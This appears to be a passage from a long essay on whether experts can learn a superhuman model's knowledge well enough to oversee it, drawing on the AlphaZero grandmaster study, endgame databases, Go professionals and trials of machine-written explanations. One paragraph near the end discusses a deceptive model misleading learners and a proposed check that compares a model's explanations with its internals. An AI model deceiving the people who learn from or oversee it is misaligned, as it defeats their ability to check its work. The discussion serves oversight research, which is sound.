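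minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every *t* up to T

Here T is the length of the line, and ‖v‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the weights with their minus signs removed. Keeping this sum small pushes most weights to zero, so that the concept depends on only a few activations. (A list made up entirely of zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so in practice the best line has to win by some margin.)

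Suppose a layer had only three activations, with the values 2, 5 and 1 in the best line and 2, 3 and 4 in a worse one. A weight of 1 on the second activation separates the lines (5 against 3), and so does a weight of −1 on the third (−1 against −4). If we add another worse line with the values 2, 6 and 3, the weight on the second activation no longer ranks the best line highest (5 against 6), but the weight on the third still does (−1 against −3). Schut and colleagues therefore compared the best line with several worse ones, including some that branch off only after a move or two. Each comparison rules out weights that had separated the lines by accident. Sometimes a line is good because it avoids something, such as losing a piece, and then the weighted sum should be lower for the best line than for the worse ones.

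To find advanced ideas, the researchers looked at positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, so the stronger one would score about 60 percent of the points against the weaker.

Schut and colleagues also had to choose which layers to search. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In the layer with 16,384 activations, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the grandmasters' games 7,857. AlphaZero's positions were no more varied in themselves, with a count of 728 against 730 for the grandmasters' positions. Schut and colleagues take this as evidence that M−H exists. The evidence is crude, because the count rises with any independent variation, whether or not it means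 anything in chess. The grandmasters' count also reflects only positions from their games, and they may know ideas they rarely get to play.

### Filtering the candidates

This procedure yields many candidate concepts, some familiar and some applicable to only one position. The teachability filter tests whether a concept helps a weaker player, here a version of AlphaZero saved earlier in its training. For each concept, Schut and colleagues collected further positions, called prototypes, where the same weights separate the best line from a worse one. Their student was the latest saved version that agreed with AlphaZero's move in fewer than 20 percent of the prototypes. They trained it to match AlphaZero's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

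Any lesson from a stronger player might help, so the researchers also trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The student improved much less with these than with the prototypes. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it reached a level on the concept that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play.

For the novelty filter, the researchers tried to reconstruct each concept first from the main directions in which the activations vary across AlphaZero's games, then from the same kind of directions for human games. The novelty score is the reconstruction error with the human set minus the error with AlphaZero's set. They repeated this with different numbers of directions and kept a concept only if AlphaZero's set had the lower error every time. A concept can therefore pass even if the human set reconstructs it quite well, as long as AlphaZero's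 set does slightly better each time.

The teachability filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates, and the novelty filter removed 27.1 percent of the rest. Of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the teachability filter, and about 17 of those would also pass the novelty filter.

Schut and colleagues attribute the loss of 97.6 percent to their rule for choosing a student, and a limit of 30 percent agreement instead of 20 would have given a different figure. The filtering therefore doesn't show that people could learn less than 2 percent of what AlphaZero knows. Nobody had shown any of the concepts to a person at this stage. A grandmaster might find a rejected concept easy, and a concept that passed might be too hard for anyone, because the student was an earlier version of its teacher and already represented chess in a similar way.

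### The bishop on g5

One of the surviving concepts involves using an opponent's weaknesses for long-term gains. In one of its puzzles, a grandmaster playing White chose a natural move, bringing a bishop into play on e3. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop to g5 (written 9.Bg5 because it is White's ninth move). Black attacks the bishop by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The position is now the same as if White had played the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

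Black castles, which puts the king behind the pawn on h6. After some exchanges in the center, Black moves a knight, opening the way for a bishop to attack White's queen. White would normally save the queen, but AlphaZero takes the knight, lets the bishop take the queen, and then takes the bishop. A queen is usually counted as 9 points, and a knight and a bishop together as 6. But White stands better because the pawn on h6 has left Black's king vulnerable, and would be losing if that pawn weren't there.

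Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas in chess, but Schut and colleagues think the combination may be new. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepares to give up a pawn near its own king to gain space, which a grandmaster called "not natural". The two puzzles don't look much alike, and Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear what they have in common. To partly explain it, they looked for links between this concept and ones that people had already labeled, and found links to controlling space and recapturing pieces.

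The researchers extracted a set of examples without a definition. They warn that any description in words would make the concept resemble familiar ones, because words already stand for familiar ideas. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes AlphaZero's concepts as "alien, but learnable" and argues that people need to coin new words for machine concepts. A radiologist would face the same difficulty if researchers gave her 50 scans that a model had grouped together and could not tell her why.

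### Teaching the grandmasters

The four grandmasters all held or had held a world championship title. Each worked on three or four concepts, with no overlap between players, for a total of 13. First, the players solved four puzzles for each concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play. Finally, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. According to the preprint, these phases took two hours, one hour and two hours. Nobody told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. A solution counted if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player had reached it by faulty reasoning.

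| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The four players solved a quarter of the puzzles before the lesson and nearly half after it. The preprint reports only percentages, which rose from 0 to 42, 33 to 58, 25 to 42 and 38 to 44. Three players had 12 puzzles per phase and the fourth had 16, so the totals were 13 of 52 before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. The journal version gives the second total as 24 of 51, though it still lists the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16.

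The final puzzles were new, so the players could not have solved them by remembering answers. They had to apply an idea to a similar but different case, which is the ability in Hills's account that oversight depends on. They are less likely to have been able to explain the idea to a colleague, since the researchers themselves had trouble explaining it.

### Other explanations for the improvement

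The four players solved 11 more puzzles after the lesson than before it, but they may not have learned AlphaZero's concepts. The final puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles between the phases at random, which prevents a systematic imbalance, but with only four puzzles per concept, the final phase could easily have received easier puzzles by chance. Nearly half the gain also came from one player, whose initial score of 0 out of 12 was probably partly bad luck. The other three went from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39.

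The players did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, equally well on 3 and worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how uncertain an average is) of 0.12. Those figures would make the gain very unlikely to be due to chance, but the standard error is too small for these results. By the usual formula, eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles give a standard error of at least about 0.3. At that minimum, a gain this large would arise by chance in about one in 50 such studies, and more often if the standard error were higher.

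After an hour of watching AlphaZero reject natural moves, the grandmasters may also have learned something more general than the concepts, which is to distrust the obvious move in every puzzle. The journal version mentions this possibility but argues that elite players look for unobvious moves anyway. Neither version of the study had a control group, which could have settled the question. Players in that group could have spent the lesson on random positions from AlphaZero's games, as the student network did in the test of teachability.

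Without that comparison, the study also doesn't answer Filan's point about Go. During the lesson, the grandmasters looked at lines of play, which are AlphaZero's output. The researchers used the network's internals only to choose the positions and sort them into concepts. If the players would have improved just as much after an hour with randomly chosen lines, looking inside the network contributed nothing to their learning.

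In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) compared groups of online workers practicing two basic chess tactics. Everyone got the same puzzles in the same order, and the program recommended a move whenever someone made a mistake. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third saw one that named the tactic. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that most explanations, whatever their quality, make learners more satisfied. The grandmasters' praise for AlphaZero's ideas as "clever" and "very nice" is therefore weak evidence that they had learned them.

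Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept, which is fair. They did not retest the players later, so the study shows only what the grandmasters could do shortly after the lesson.

### Agreement is not oversight

Schut and colleagues scored the players by whether they found AlphaZero's move. This is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero is much stronger than any person. But a test of agreement cannot measure oversight capacity, because an overseer who accepted every move AlphaZero proposed would score perfectly on it despite having a hit rate of zero.

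In the preprint, one grandmaster calls AlphaZero's advance of a pawn to g4 "definitely a wrong move" in practice. The grandmaster may have missed the point of the move. But human opponents get tired and run short of time, and the best move against perfect play may be a poor choice against them. AlphaZero may also be wrong by its own standards, and the preprint cites research by Lan and colleagues suggesting that deliberately chosen changes to a position can mislead it. The scoring gave no credit for a justified objection on either ground.

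Learning AlphaZero's concepts should make a player less likely to reject a good move. A grandmaster who thinks 9.Bg5 wastes time would raise a false alarm, but probably not after seeing the queen sacrifice. The hit rate could rise or fall. A player who understands why the pawn on h6 matters could notice when AlphaZero tries the same sacrifice without it, but one who has only learned to respect AlphaZero's strange moves may accept one that is a blunder.

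Chess would be a good place to find out. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) notes that people can treat a modern engine as an oracle if it has enough time to search. Researchers could use such an engine to find positions where AlphaZero's network chose badly and mix them with positions where it chose well. Grandmasters would accept or reject each of the network's moves before and after a lesson, which would give a hit rate and a false alarm rate. Schut and colleagues had the players propose moves instead, so their data cannot provide either rate.

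### Later work in chess and beyond

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, and the researchers withheld the players' individual answers for privacy. Outsiders could use Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero that still competes among the top chess engines, but they would also need several elite players with hours to spare.

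The closest extension tries to explain an engine's moves in words. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, had language models propose chess motifs as small programs that return true or false for any position. They kept a motif if it was true of winning positions at least one percentage point more often than of losing ones in a sample of 200,000. To explain a move, they picked the motifs that best distinguished the positions it leads to from those a weaker move leads to. The method also found useful motifs in Go, draughts and shogi.

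The researchers tested each explanation on positions that the language model had not seen, including near misses, in which a player starts on the good line and then loses the advantage. They scored each motif by its accuracy on the kind of position it handled worst. When the researchers simply asked the models for motifs, Claude Fable 5 averaged only 3.1 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 6.2 percent. An explanation could fit every example the model was shown and still fail on new positions. One faulty motif was that Black had a pawn on d6, which was true of the good examples and false of the bad ones but had little to do with who was winning. Motifs from the collected set raised the averages to 29.6 and 20.5 percent.

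Fifteen titled players compared the explanations and preferred those built from the collected motifs 59.9 percent of the time. The confidence interval runs from 48.5 to 70.9 percent, so they may have had no real preference. Press and Golubev did not test whether anyone learned from the explanations, and they do not claim that the motifs reproduce the engine's reasoning. Many of the motifs are ideas any club player knows, such as having more material or keeping both bishops. They are easy to read largely because they belong to M∩H. The concepts from AlphaZero are more likely to belong to M−H, but nobody has managed to put them into words.

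Been Kim, who worked on the AlphaZero study, is also the first author of the proposal that language models teach in conversation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to evaluate, because the learner's replies become part of the method. A controlled trial outside chess, reported in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), gives some reason for caution. Participants trained on electrical circuits and then had to apply the same strategy in two related domains. Those who received machine-written explanations did no better than those who had worked out the strategy themselves, even though the explanations had earned higher ratings than other automatic ones.

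The grandmasters were also unusual learners. Schut and colleagues chose them because people at the limit of human knowledge seemed most likely to grasp something just beyond it, and they acknowledge that other learners may need to be taught differently. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) found that the move sequences engines recommend are often too demanding for most players, especially non-experts. The safeguard has to work for ordinary radiologists, and results from four world champions are a poor guide to what radiologists could learn from examples alone.

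Extraction may also be hardest where it would be most valuable. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85 percent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which account for its superior play, accuracy was only 50 to 65 percent. Olah had conjectured that concepts would become more alien as models grew stronger, and a similar shift seems to occur across the layers of this one model. Lomasov and colleagues also report that the network drops to nearly amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares, so some of what it had learned must have depended on familiar positions. The AlphaZero study looked only at standard chess, so nobody knows how far its concepts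 would carry over to such variants.

Schut and colleagues suggest that their method could work for other systems, but they did not test it on any. The method compares good and bad continuations of the same position, which AlphaZero's search supplies. A model that classifies scans usually has no such search, so researchers would have to build their own comparisons, for example between patients who turned out to have cancer and similar patients who did not. Chess players can also test an idea by playing it and seeing whether it wins. If a direction in a scan-reading model separated the two groups of patients, it might represent an unknown sign of cancer or the faint marks left by the scanner that the hospital uses for its sickest patients.

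## Correct answers that people could not learn from

An endgame database is a table that gives the correct result for every chess position with a particular few pieces left on the board. Anyone with a copy can look up any of these positions, whereas Schut and colleagues had to search a network for AlphaZero's concepts, and AlphaZero may sometimes be wrong. If access to a machine's knowledge were enough to make people competent, people should be able to learn to play these endgames well by studying the database. In the 1980s, a leading expert on endgames spent a long time trying to do this.

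### Building a database backwards from checkmate

Ken Thompson of Bell Labs, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, built an early database for the ending of king and queen against king and rook. Friedel (2018), in *How God plays chess*, passes on Thompson's explanation of the method. The program generates every legal position with those four pieces, about 1.9 million of them, and marks with a 0 those in which a king is in checkmate. Then it works backwards:

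- It takes back one move from each position marked 0. Whoever is to move in the resulting position can give checkmate at once, so the program marks it 1.
- It looks for positions in which every legal move leads to a position marked 1. The player to move there cannot escape checkmate on the next move, so the program marks them 2.
- It marks with a 3 any remaining position from which some move leads to a 2, and continues until it finds nothing more to mark.

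The numbers are counts of both players' moves. The highest was 61, so the side with the queen needs at most 31 moves of its own to win. More than 90 percent of the positions received a number. To play perfectly from one of these, the winning side picks a move that leads to the lowest number, and the losing side picks one that leads to the highest.

The table contains no reasons for any of this, and its moves can mislead someone who tries to infer the reasons. In drawn positions, Thompson's program would sometimes give up its extra material, since the result was a draw either way. A person who copied this would lose good chances to win against opponents who make mistakes.

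Strong players expected the queen to win easily. At a 1977 conference in Toronto, two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, tried repeatedly to beat the database's defense and failed. *From Chinese Room to Human Window* (van Emden and Vellino) quotes an account by the British AI researcher Donald Michie, in which the two players wanted to know the key ideas behind the defense but could not get them from the program or from Thompson.

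Friedel later watched other champions fail, but he also describes a success. Peter Leko, then 14 and later a leading grandmaster, went wrong against the computer one evening while staying at Friedel's house. By breakfast he had worked out a strategy in his head, and he then won flawlessly. So a database can be a good practice opponent for someone who can find the ideas himself. But Leko was exceptionally talented, and the ending was one of the easier ones that had defeated experts.

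### The human window

Michie thought that programs for important tasks should work in ways people could follow. A program can play a chess ending perfectly by very different methods. At one extreme, it contains only the rules and searches through moves and replies until it finds a win. At the other, it looks up the answer in a database and calculates almost nothing.

People can understand the searching program but cannot carry out its search themselves. Muggleton and Michie, in *Machine intelligibility and the duality principle*, write that short-term memory holds about seven items and that retrieving something from long-term memory takes about two seconds. If each player always had ten moves to choose from, looking three moves ahead for both sides would mean following a million lines of play.

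Anyone could look up moves in a printed copy of a chess endgame database, much as they would look up numbers in a telephone directory, but they would not learn why a move was good. Nor could anyone memorize the database. The one for two bishops against a knight covers about 250 million positions, and reading one a second without a break would take nearly eight years.

Michie's "human window" is the range between these extremes, where people can both understand a program and carry it out in their heads. One such program might group positions by a few visible features and recommend a move for each group. Another might split the ending into stages with a goal for each, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, so that the player only has to search a few moves ahead. Michie wanted researchers to find out whether a given task has a human window and, if it does, to write a program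 within that range.

His reason was oversight. In the 1970s, the Dutch steel company Hoogovens put a rolling mill under computer control and kept its operators to override the computer if it seemed about to malfunction. According to van Emden and Vellino, the operators could not make sense of what the mill was doing. At first they were tempted to step in when the computer was right, and after they learned to hold back, they failed to step in when it was wrong. The computer ran the mill in a way that their own experience did not explain, which was a more basic problem than the lack of practice Bainbridge would have predicted.

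### Short rules that nobody could read

The obvious way to bring a database into the human window is to compress it. Ross Quinlan, a computer scientist, wrote a program called ID3 that turns a set of examples into a decision tree, a series of questions that ends in an answer. *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (Michie, 1985) describes how Quinlan applied ID3 to the chess endgame of rook against knight, to recognize positions in which the side with the rook can make a move that guarantees checkmate or the capture of the knight on its next turn. Chess masters can take half a minute over such a position and occasionally get it wrong.

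Quinlan chose 49 features of a chess position and gave ID3 715 examples. In 34 seconds it produced a decision tree with 177 nodes, which was as accurate as the best program Quinlan had written by hand over several months, and five times as fast. But a chess master who looked at the tree could not understand any part of it. Michie's laboratory found the same with other chess material, and engineers had the same problem when finding faults in circuit boards.

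A tree of 177 nodes is tiny compared with a database, and a chess player could check the answer to each of its questions. But ID3 chose the questions to separate the examples efficiently, so their order did not necessarily make sense to a player. Michie's remedy was to break a problem into smaller ones that people already recognized, and have the program learn a short rule for each.

Machine-made rules can also improve on an expert's. In the 1970s, researchers in Illinois worked with Barry Jacobsen, a plant pathologist, on diagnosing 19 diseases of soybeans. Jacobsen's own rules were right in 83 percent of 376 new cases. Rules that a program had learned from 307 diagnosed plants were right in all but one. Jacobsen revised his rules and reached 93 percent, then gave up trying to improve them and adopted the machine's as his reference. He gained accuracy by doing so, but it is less clear that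 he became better at diagnosing plants without consulting the rules, which is what domain understanding requires.

Michie's definition of ultra-strong machine learning, from 1988, addresses that question. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) sets out the definition, along with two weaker ones:

| Kind of machine learning | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Weak | The machine's predictions improve as it learns from data |
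| Strong | It also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols |
| Ultra-strong | It also teaches this to people, who then perform measurably better than they could by studying the data alone |

Quinlan's tree was strong but not ultra-strong. To be ultra-strong for a chess ending, where the data are the database itself, a machine's teaching has to help a player more than studying the database alone would. The explanations of electrical circuits in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* failed a test of this kind. Bad teaching can even leave learners worse off than those who study alone. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020), this happened when machine-learned rules fell outside people's cognitive limits.

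### Roycroft and the two bishops

John Roycroft edited *EG*, a magazine about chess endgames, and had written a standard book on them. He was a strong player but not a master. In an earlier test by the researchers Kopec and Niblett, he had played the endgame of rook against knight without an inaccurate move. For the new experiment he chose two bishops against a knight, because he thought it too complex for any specialist to master unaided.

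Experts had generally assumed this ending was a draw. In 1851, the analysts Kling and Horwitz had described a fortress that the defender can set up near a corner of the board. At Roycroft's suggestion, Thompson computed the database and found that the bishops nearly always win, although the win can take up to 66 moves.

Roycroft began studying in October 1984. As he explains in a chapter reprinted in Michie and Hayes-Michie's *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (1988), he could use any aid except the database, though he could use 12 sample lines of play from it that he already had. He then played against the database, which never makes a mistake, to measure his skill before he had free access to it.

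His own description of one of the longest wins, which he had published in 1983, suggests where the difficulty lay. He divided it into five phases:

1. White frees a trapped king or bishop, which may take a dozen moves.
2. White slowly forces Black out of the center and into the fortress, in about 14 moves.
3. White reaches one of only four known positions that drive the king out of the fortress for good, in about 8 moves.
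4. Black tries again and again to rebuild the fortress, and ends up at the edge of the board after more than 20 moves.
5. White wins the knight in the last 12 moves or so.

Four of the five phases give a player something to aim for. The exception is the fourth, which Roycroft called "complex, fluid, lengthy and difficult", noting that no textbook covered it. He could describe how it began and ended but had no rule for getting from one to the other, so a player who has memorized all five phases can still spend 20 moves in the middle without knowing how to make progress.

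After the first test, Roycroft had unlimited use of the database to look up all the best moves in any position and how long the win would take. Guid, Možina, Sadikov and Bratko, computer scientists who later worked on a different ending, described the outcome as limited success after a year. Michie and Hayes-Michie reported that Roycroft was unable to master the whole ending but achieved at least partial mastery.

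The experiment tested one man on one ending, and nobody studied for the same time without the database as a comparison. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that experts need only access to correct answers. Roycroft was highly motivated and knew the subject as well as almost anyone. He had already shown with rook against knight that he could learn an ending to perfection. He also had access to every correct answer, which no radiologist will ever have.

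### Three readings of one win

Michie and Hayes-Michie then turned to an ending they expected to be even harder, queen against two bishops. They invited 13 chess masters and analysts to comment on a single perfectly played win of 71 moves, and enclosed Roycroft's five phases as a model. Only three replied, all on condition of anonymity. Michie and Hayes-Michie suspected that the difficulty had put the others off, though they may have had other reasons for not replying.

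The three described the win's structure differently. One thought it had no special phases. Another divided it at moves 5, 24 and 60. The third divided it at moves 10 and 43, and compared the queen to a dog driving sheep into a pen. When experts divide the same win differently, they may be imposing the divisions themselves. The player who had divided it at moves 5, 24 and 60 raised this possibility, asking of the phases, "are they really there?" He recognized every individual maneuver from earlier chess practice, but he could see no pattern that a player could use to choose the next one, and suspected that none existed.

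The three saw only one game, which may have been too little to learn much from. One of them did learn that the queen can win unless the bishops reach one particular defensive setup. A player who knows this will keep playing for a win in positions where he might once have agreed to a draw. Players easily learned facts like this from databases, including that two bishops beat a knight, but found it much harder to learn how to win those endgames.

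He also remarked that players have no need of the shortest win. They need an organized procedure that works.

### A list of goals for bishop and knight

Guid, Možina, Sadikov and Bratko produced such a procedure for checkmating a lone king with a bishop and a knight, an ending that many good players find difficult. The winning side can force checkmate only in a corner of the bishop's color, so a defender who knows this moves the king toward one of the other two corners. With perfect play, the win takes at most 33 moves.

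The researchers did not expect a program to find teachable rules in the database alone, so they had a chess expert explain in ordinary chess terms why certain moves were good. A learning program looked for positions that the explanation got wrong, and the expert then refined the explanation while keeping its concepts familiar.

The result was a short list of goals in order of priority. Delivering checkmate comes first, and lower goals include confining the king near the right corner, blocking its way to the wrong one and driving it to the edge. At each turn, the player goes down the list and pursues the first achievable goal. This needs only a short search, because the player has to see only as far as the next goal, not all the way to checkmate.

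Following the list often takes longer than necessary. Suppose the quickest win lets the king leave the edge for a few moves, because an exact sequence will trap it later. The database's perfect player would choose that line, while a person following the list would keep the king confined and win more slowly. The delay matters little in chess, because a player can normally claim a draw only after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and even the longest of these wins leaves 17 moves to spare.

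Chess teachers who reviewed the instructions considered them suitable for teaching. This is encouraging because teachers know what students can follow, but it is not evidence that students learned. To meet Michie's criterion, students taught from the instructions would have to do better than students who spent the same time practicing against the database. The instructions are still a better example of knowledge extraction than anything Roycroft had, because the researchers turned the answers into something a person could carry out.

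The bishop and knight ending was also a favorable case because chess players had understood the broad plan long before computers, so the program and the expert were improving an existing human method. No such method existed for much of the win with two bishops.

### What a learnable rule gives up

A rule simple enough to learn will usually be less accurate than the system it came from. The bishop-and-knight list is only slower, but in other fields the loss of accuracy could matter much more. Someone who used the list to check the database's moves would wrongly object whenever the database gave a faster route.

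The same can happen with a model that does make mistakes. Suppose a model that reads scans is wrong in 5 cases out of 100, and a radiologist has learned a simplified rule that is wrong in 10. Suppose also that each scan poses a yes-or-no question, that the rule's mistakes are independent of the model's, and that she rejects every finding that conflicts with the rule. On average she will reject 4.5 of the 5 wrong findings, or 90 percent, but also 9.5 of the 95 correct ones, so she will add more errors than she removes.

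She could still use the rule to choose which findings to examine more closely, if she has another way to settle them. But if researchers extracted the rule from the model, it will probably share some of the model's mistakes. That would lower her hit rate without a corresponding drop in false alarms.

Better teaching could narrow the gap between rule and model, but perhaps not close it. The rules of chess and an instruction to search are a short and complete description of the endgame of two bishops against a knight, but there may be no description that is both short enough to remember and quick enough to use. Nobody has proved that none exists, and we would also expect Roycroft's difficulties if a good one existed but nobody had found it yet.

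Medicine could contain regularities of the same kind. A model might detect a cancer from hundreds of faint features that mean little alone and whose importance depends on the others. Even if the pattern were real and researchers could inspect the model's full calculation, there might be nothing a radiologist could learn to apply. A rule built from the ten most important features would be easier to teach, but it would fail when the other features decided the answer.

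## Whether learning from a model lasts and whether it replaces practice

A rule learned from a model helps an overseer only if she still remembers it when it applies, perhaps years later. She also needs the rest of her skills. The third premise, that learning a model's knowledge keeps experts competent, therefore combines two claims. There is some evidence for the first, that people retain what they learn from a model, but much less for the second, that retaining it keeps them competent.

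### A strategy handed down from machines

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested whether people would keep a machine's discovery after the machine was removed. They recruited 1,155 people online for a puzzle in which a player makes ten moves through a network of 12 places. Each link between places is worth between −50 and +400 points, and the player sees only the links that lead out of the current place. A player who always takes the best available link can win 200 points a move, for a total of at most 2,000. A player who instead accepts three losses of 50 at the start gets access to the 400-point links and can finish with 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650 points.

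The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of them, three of the eight founding players were programs that had learned the puzzle by trial and error. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and picked one to learn from. They watched that player's solutions to four networks, repeated them, and then solved four new networks alone. The players did not know whether they were learning from a person or a program.

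Of the 600 people in the populations without programs, one discovered the strategy of accepting losses, and four others learned it from that person. The strategy reached people in all 15 populations with programs. It lasted through every generation in nine of them, although the programs took part only at the start, and died out in the other six.

Players seem to have understood the strategy. Each network was new, so repeating a sequence of moves would not have worked. When asked to describe their approach, about 30 to 50 percent of players in each later generation mentioned accepting losses, compared with almost none in the populations without programs.

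However, a population counted as having kept the strategy if its best players in each generation used it, even if most of the others did not. Players who learned directly from the programs' generation scored about 405 points more per network than their counterparts in the all-human populations. By the last generation the advantage was about 229 points, though these estimates are uncertain enough that the decline could be chance. A typical session lasted only 14 minutes, so nobody had to remember anything for long. The strategy survived by passing from one person to the next, so the result is better evidence about whether a profession can keep a machine's discovery than about whether one of its members will remember it a year later.

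Brinkmann and colleagues propose three conditions for a machine's discovery to change how people solve problems. The discovery must be hard for people to find by themselves, easy to learn and pass on, and visibly better than what they already do. In pilot experiments, people found the simpler strategies without help and could not learn strategies that required a long, exact sequence of moves. In a computer simulation, adding machines made no lasting difference if learners chose whom to copy at random, because they had no way to favor the better strategy.

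Brinkmann and colleagues give AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of a discovery that fails these conditions. It is much better at this than people are, but the researchers note that its discoveries have not yet given anyone new intuitions about how proteins fold. They classify it as something people cannot learn or preserve, which may be premature. Perhaps nobody has yet extracted what AlphaFold has learned, in which case we don't know whether people could learn it.

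Radiologists are in a less favorable position than people solving the puzzle. The puzzle's winning strategy fits in one short sentence, and the score showed immediately that it worked. A new sign of cancer may be too subtle to describe. A radiologist may also wait a year to find out whether a spot was a tumor, so she would have trouble seeing for herself that the new sign was better than the old ones.

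### What Go professionals learned

Professional Go players have had years to learn from programs. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used the superhuman program KataGo to evaluate 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. They estimated how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's preferred move. The quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016.

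The players could have achieved this by memorizing the programs' openings. Shin and colleagues ran several checks:

- They removed the 40 percent or so of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves had improved by a similar amount.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99 percent of games have followed a sequence that nobody had played before, but these moves had improved too.
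- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. A memorized sequence would be no help there, and these replies had also improved.

Memorizing whole openings therefore cannot explain all of the improvement, but copying on a smaller scale could explain some of it. A position that is new as a whole can still contain a familiar pattern in one corner, where a player can reuse something copied from a program. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may be its second choice, which the player may also have seen. The player still has to judge which pattern suits the rest of the board.

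The moves that first departed from known sequences of play are better evidence of judgment. Before 2016, such a move lowered the player's chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points more than other moves did. Afterwards the difference was about 0.1 points, so professionals had become better at choosing these moves.

The improvement does not seem to extend to the whole game. The 2023 study covered only the first 60 moves. An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), covered entire games by 357 Korean professionals, averaging 216 moves per game. The players had improved in the first 50 moves but showed no visible improvement from move 51 to move 140, when the two sides' stones are fighting each other and the players fall furthest short of the program.

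The timing of the improvement suggests that players learned more from using AI programs than from studying the programs' games. For 19 months after AlphaGo's victory, players could study its games but could not use the program, and their moves hardly improved. In October 2017, volunteers released Leela Zero, a program that anyone could run. Tools built on such programs showed the moves under consideration, the chance of winning after each, and how play would probably continue. Players could also try their own moves and see how the program responded. The quality of play rose markedly after Leela Zero's release.

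Shin and colleagues conclude that people learn from a machine's reasoning rather than from its actions alone. This is plausible, but the new tools also let players practice as much as they wanted with immediate feedback, which may have been what helped. By the time the tools appeared, players had also had longer to absorb AlphaGo's games. The tools displayed the results of a search, but not the concepts the network had learned.

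Players doing South Korea's compulsory military service are a useful comparison group because they had little time or computing power to study with the programs. They did not improve, and after October 2017 players with access gained about 0.28 percentage points per move relative to them. This makes it more likely that access to the programs caused the improvement, although service also kept players away from colleagues who were studying with the programs.

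### Teaching by conversation

The Go tools left players to work out for themselves why a move was good. Kim and colleagues propose conversational teaching in which the model would explain reasons like these without being asked. They call this agentic interpretability because the model actively helps people understand it.

Their definition concerns understanding the model, whereas a radiologist needs to understand lungs. But they also want to teach people what models have learned about the world, including ideas we have no words for. One technique they discuss adds a new word for a concept to the model's vocabulary, so that a learner can discuss the concept with the model. This might help with concepts like those from AlphaZero, which Schut and colleagues could show to the grandmasters but not define.

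Kim and colleagues admit that a deceptive model could mislead the learner, and they suggest a partial remedy called "open-model surgery". Researchers would question the model while switching off or amplifying parts of its network, then compare its explanations with the effects of those changes. A deceptive model would have to keep its answers consistent with evidence from its own internals. The method is so far only a proposal, and it would do little about honest mistakes, since a model's explanation can match its internals perfectly and still be wrong about the domain.

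Teaching through conversation is also hard to check, because no two conversations are alike. If researchers publish a new sign of cancer, every radiologist can read and criticize the same description, but if a model teaches the sign in a thousand private conversations, radiologists have no common text to review, and an error in one conversation may go unnoticed. Kim and colleagues propose that the model write a summary at the end of each conversation, which the learner's colleagues could at least check.

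### Tests of machine-written explanations

Experiments on whether people learn from a model's explanations have had mixed results. In the circuit trial reported in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, people had to find a fault with as few tests as possible. The best strategy is to choose the test that divides the remaining possible faults most evenly, so that either result eliminates about half of them. A program learned this strategy, language models explained it in plain English, and the researchers chose explanations they had checked for errors.

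Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned from examples with feedback on their answers, 62 also received the models' explanations, and 42 received short explanations by experts instead. The three groups did not differ significantly on the circuits or on either of the related problems, so the models' explanations did not meet Michie's criterion.

The experts' explanations may have helped some participants. Among the 56 who did well on their first problem, those who had read the experts' explanations did considerably better on the circuits than either of the other groups. The researchers divided up the participants this way only afterwards, so another trial would have to confirm the result. They suspect that the models' explanations were too long for such a simple strategy. Three language models, two of which had helped to write the explanations, gave the long ones higher grades, so a developer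 who relied on those grades would have chosen the less useful text. Current models can presumably write better explanations than the 2025 models in the trial, but developers will still need to test those explanations on people.

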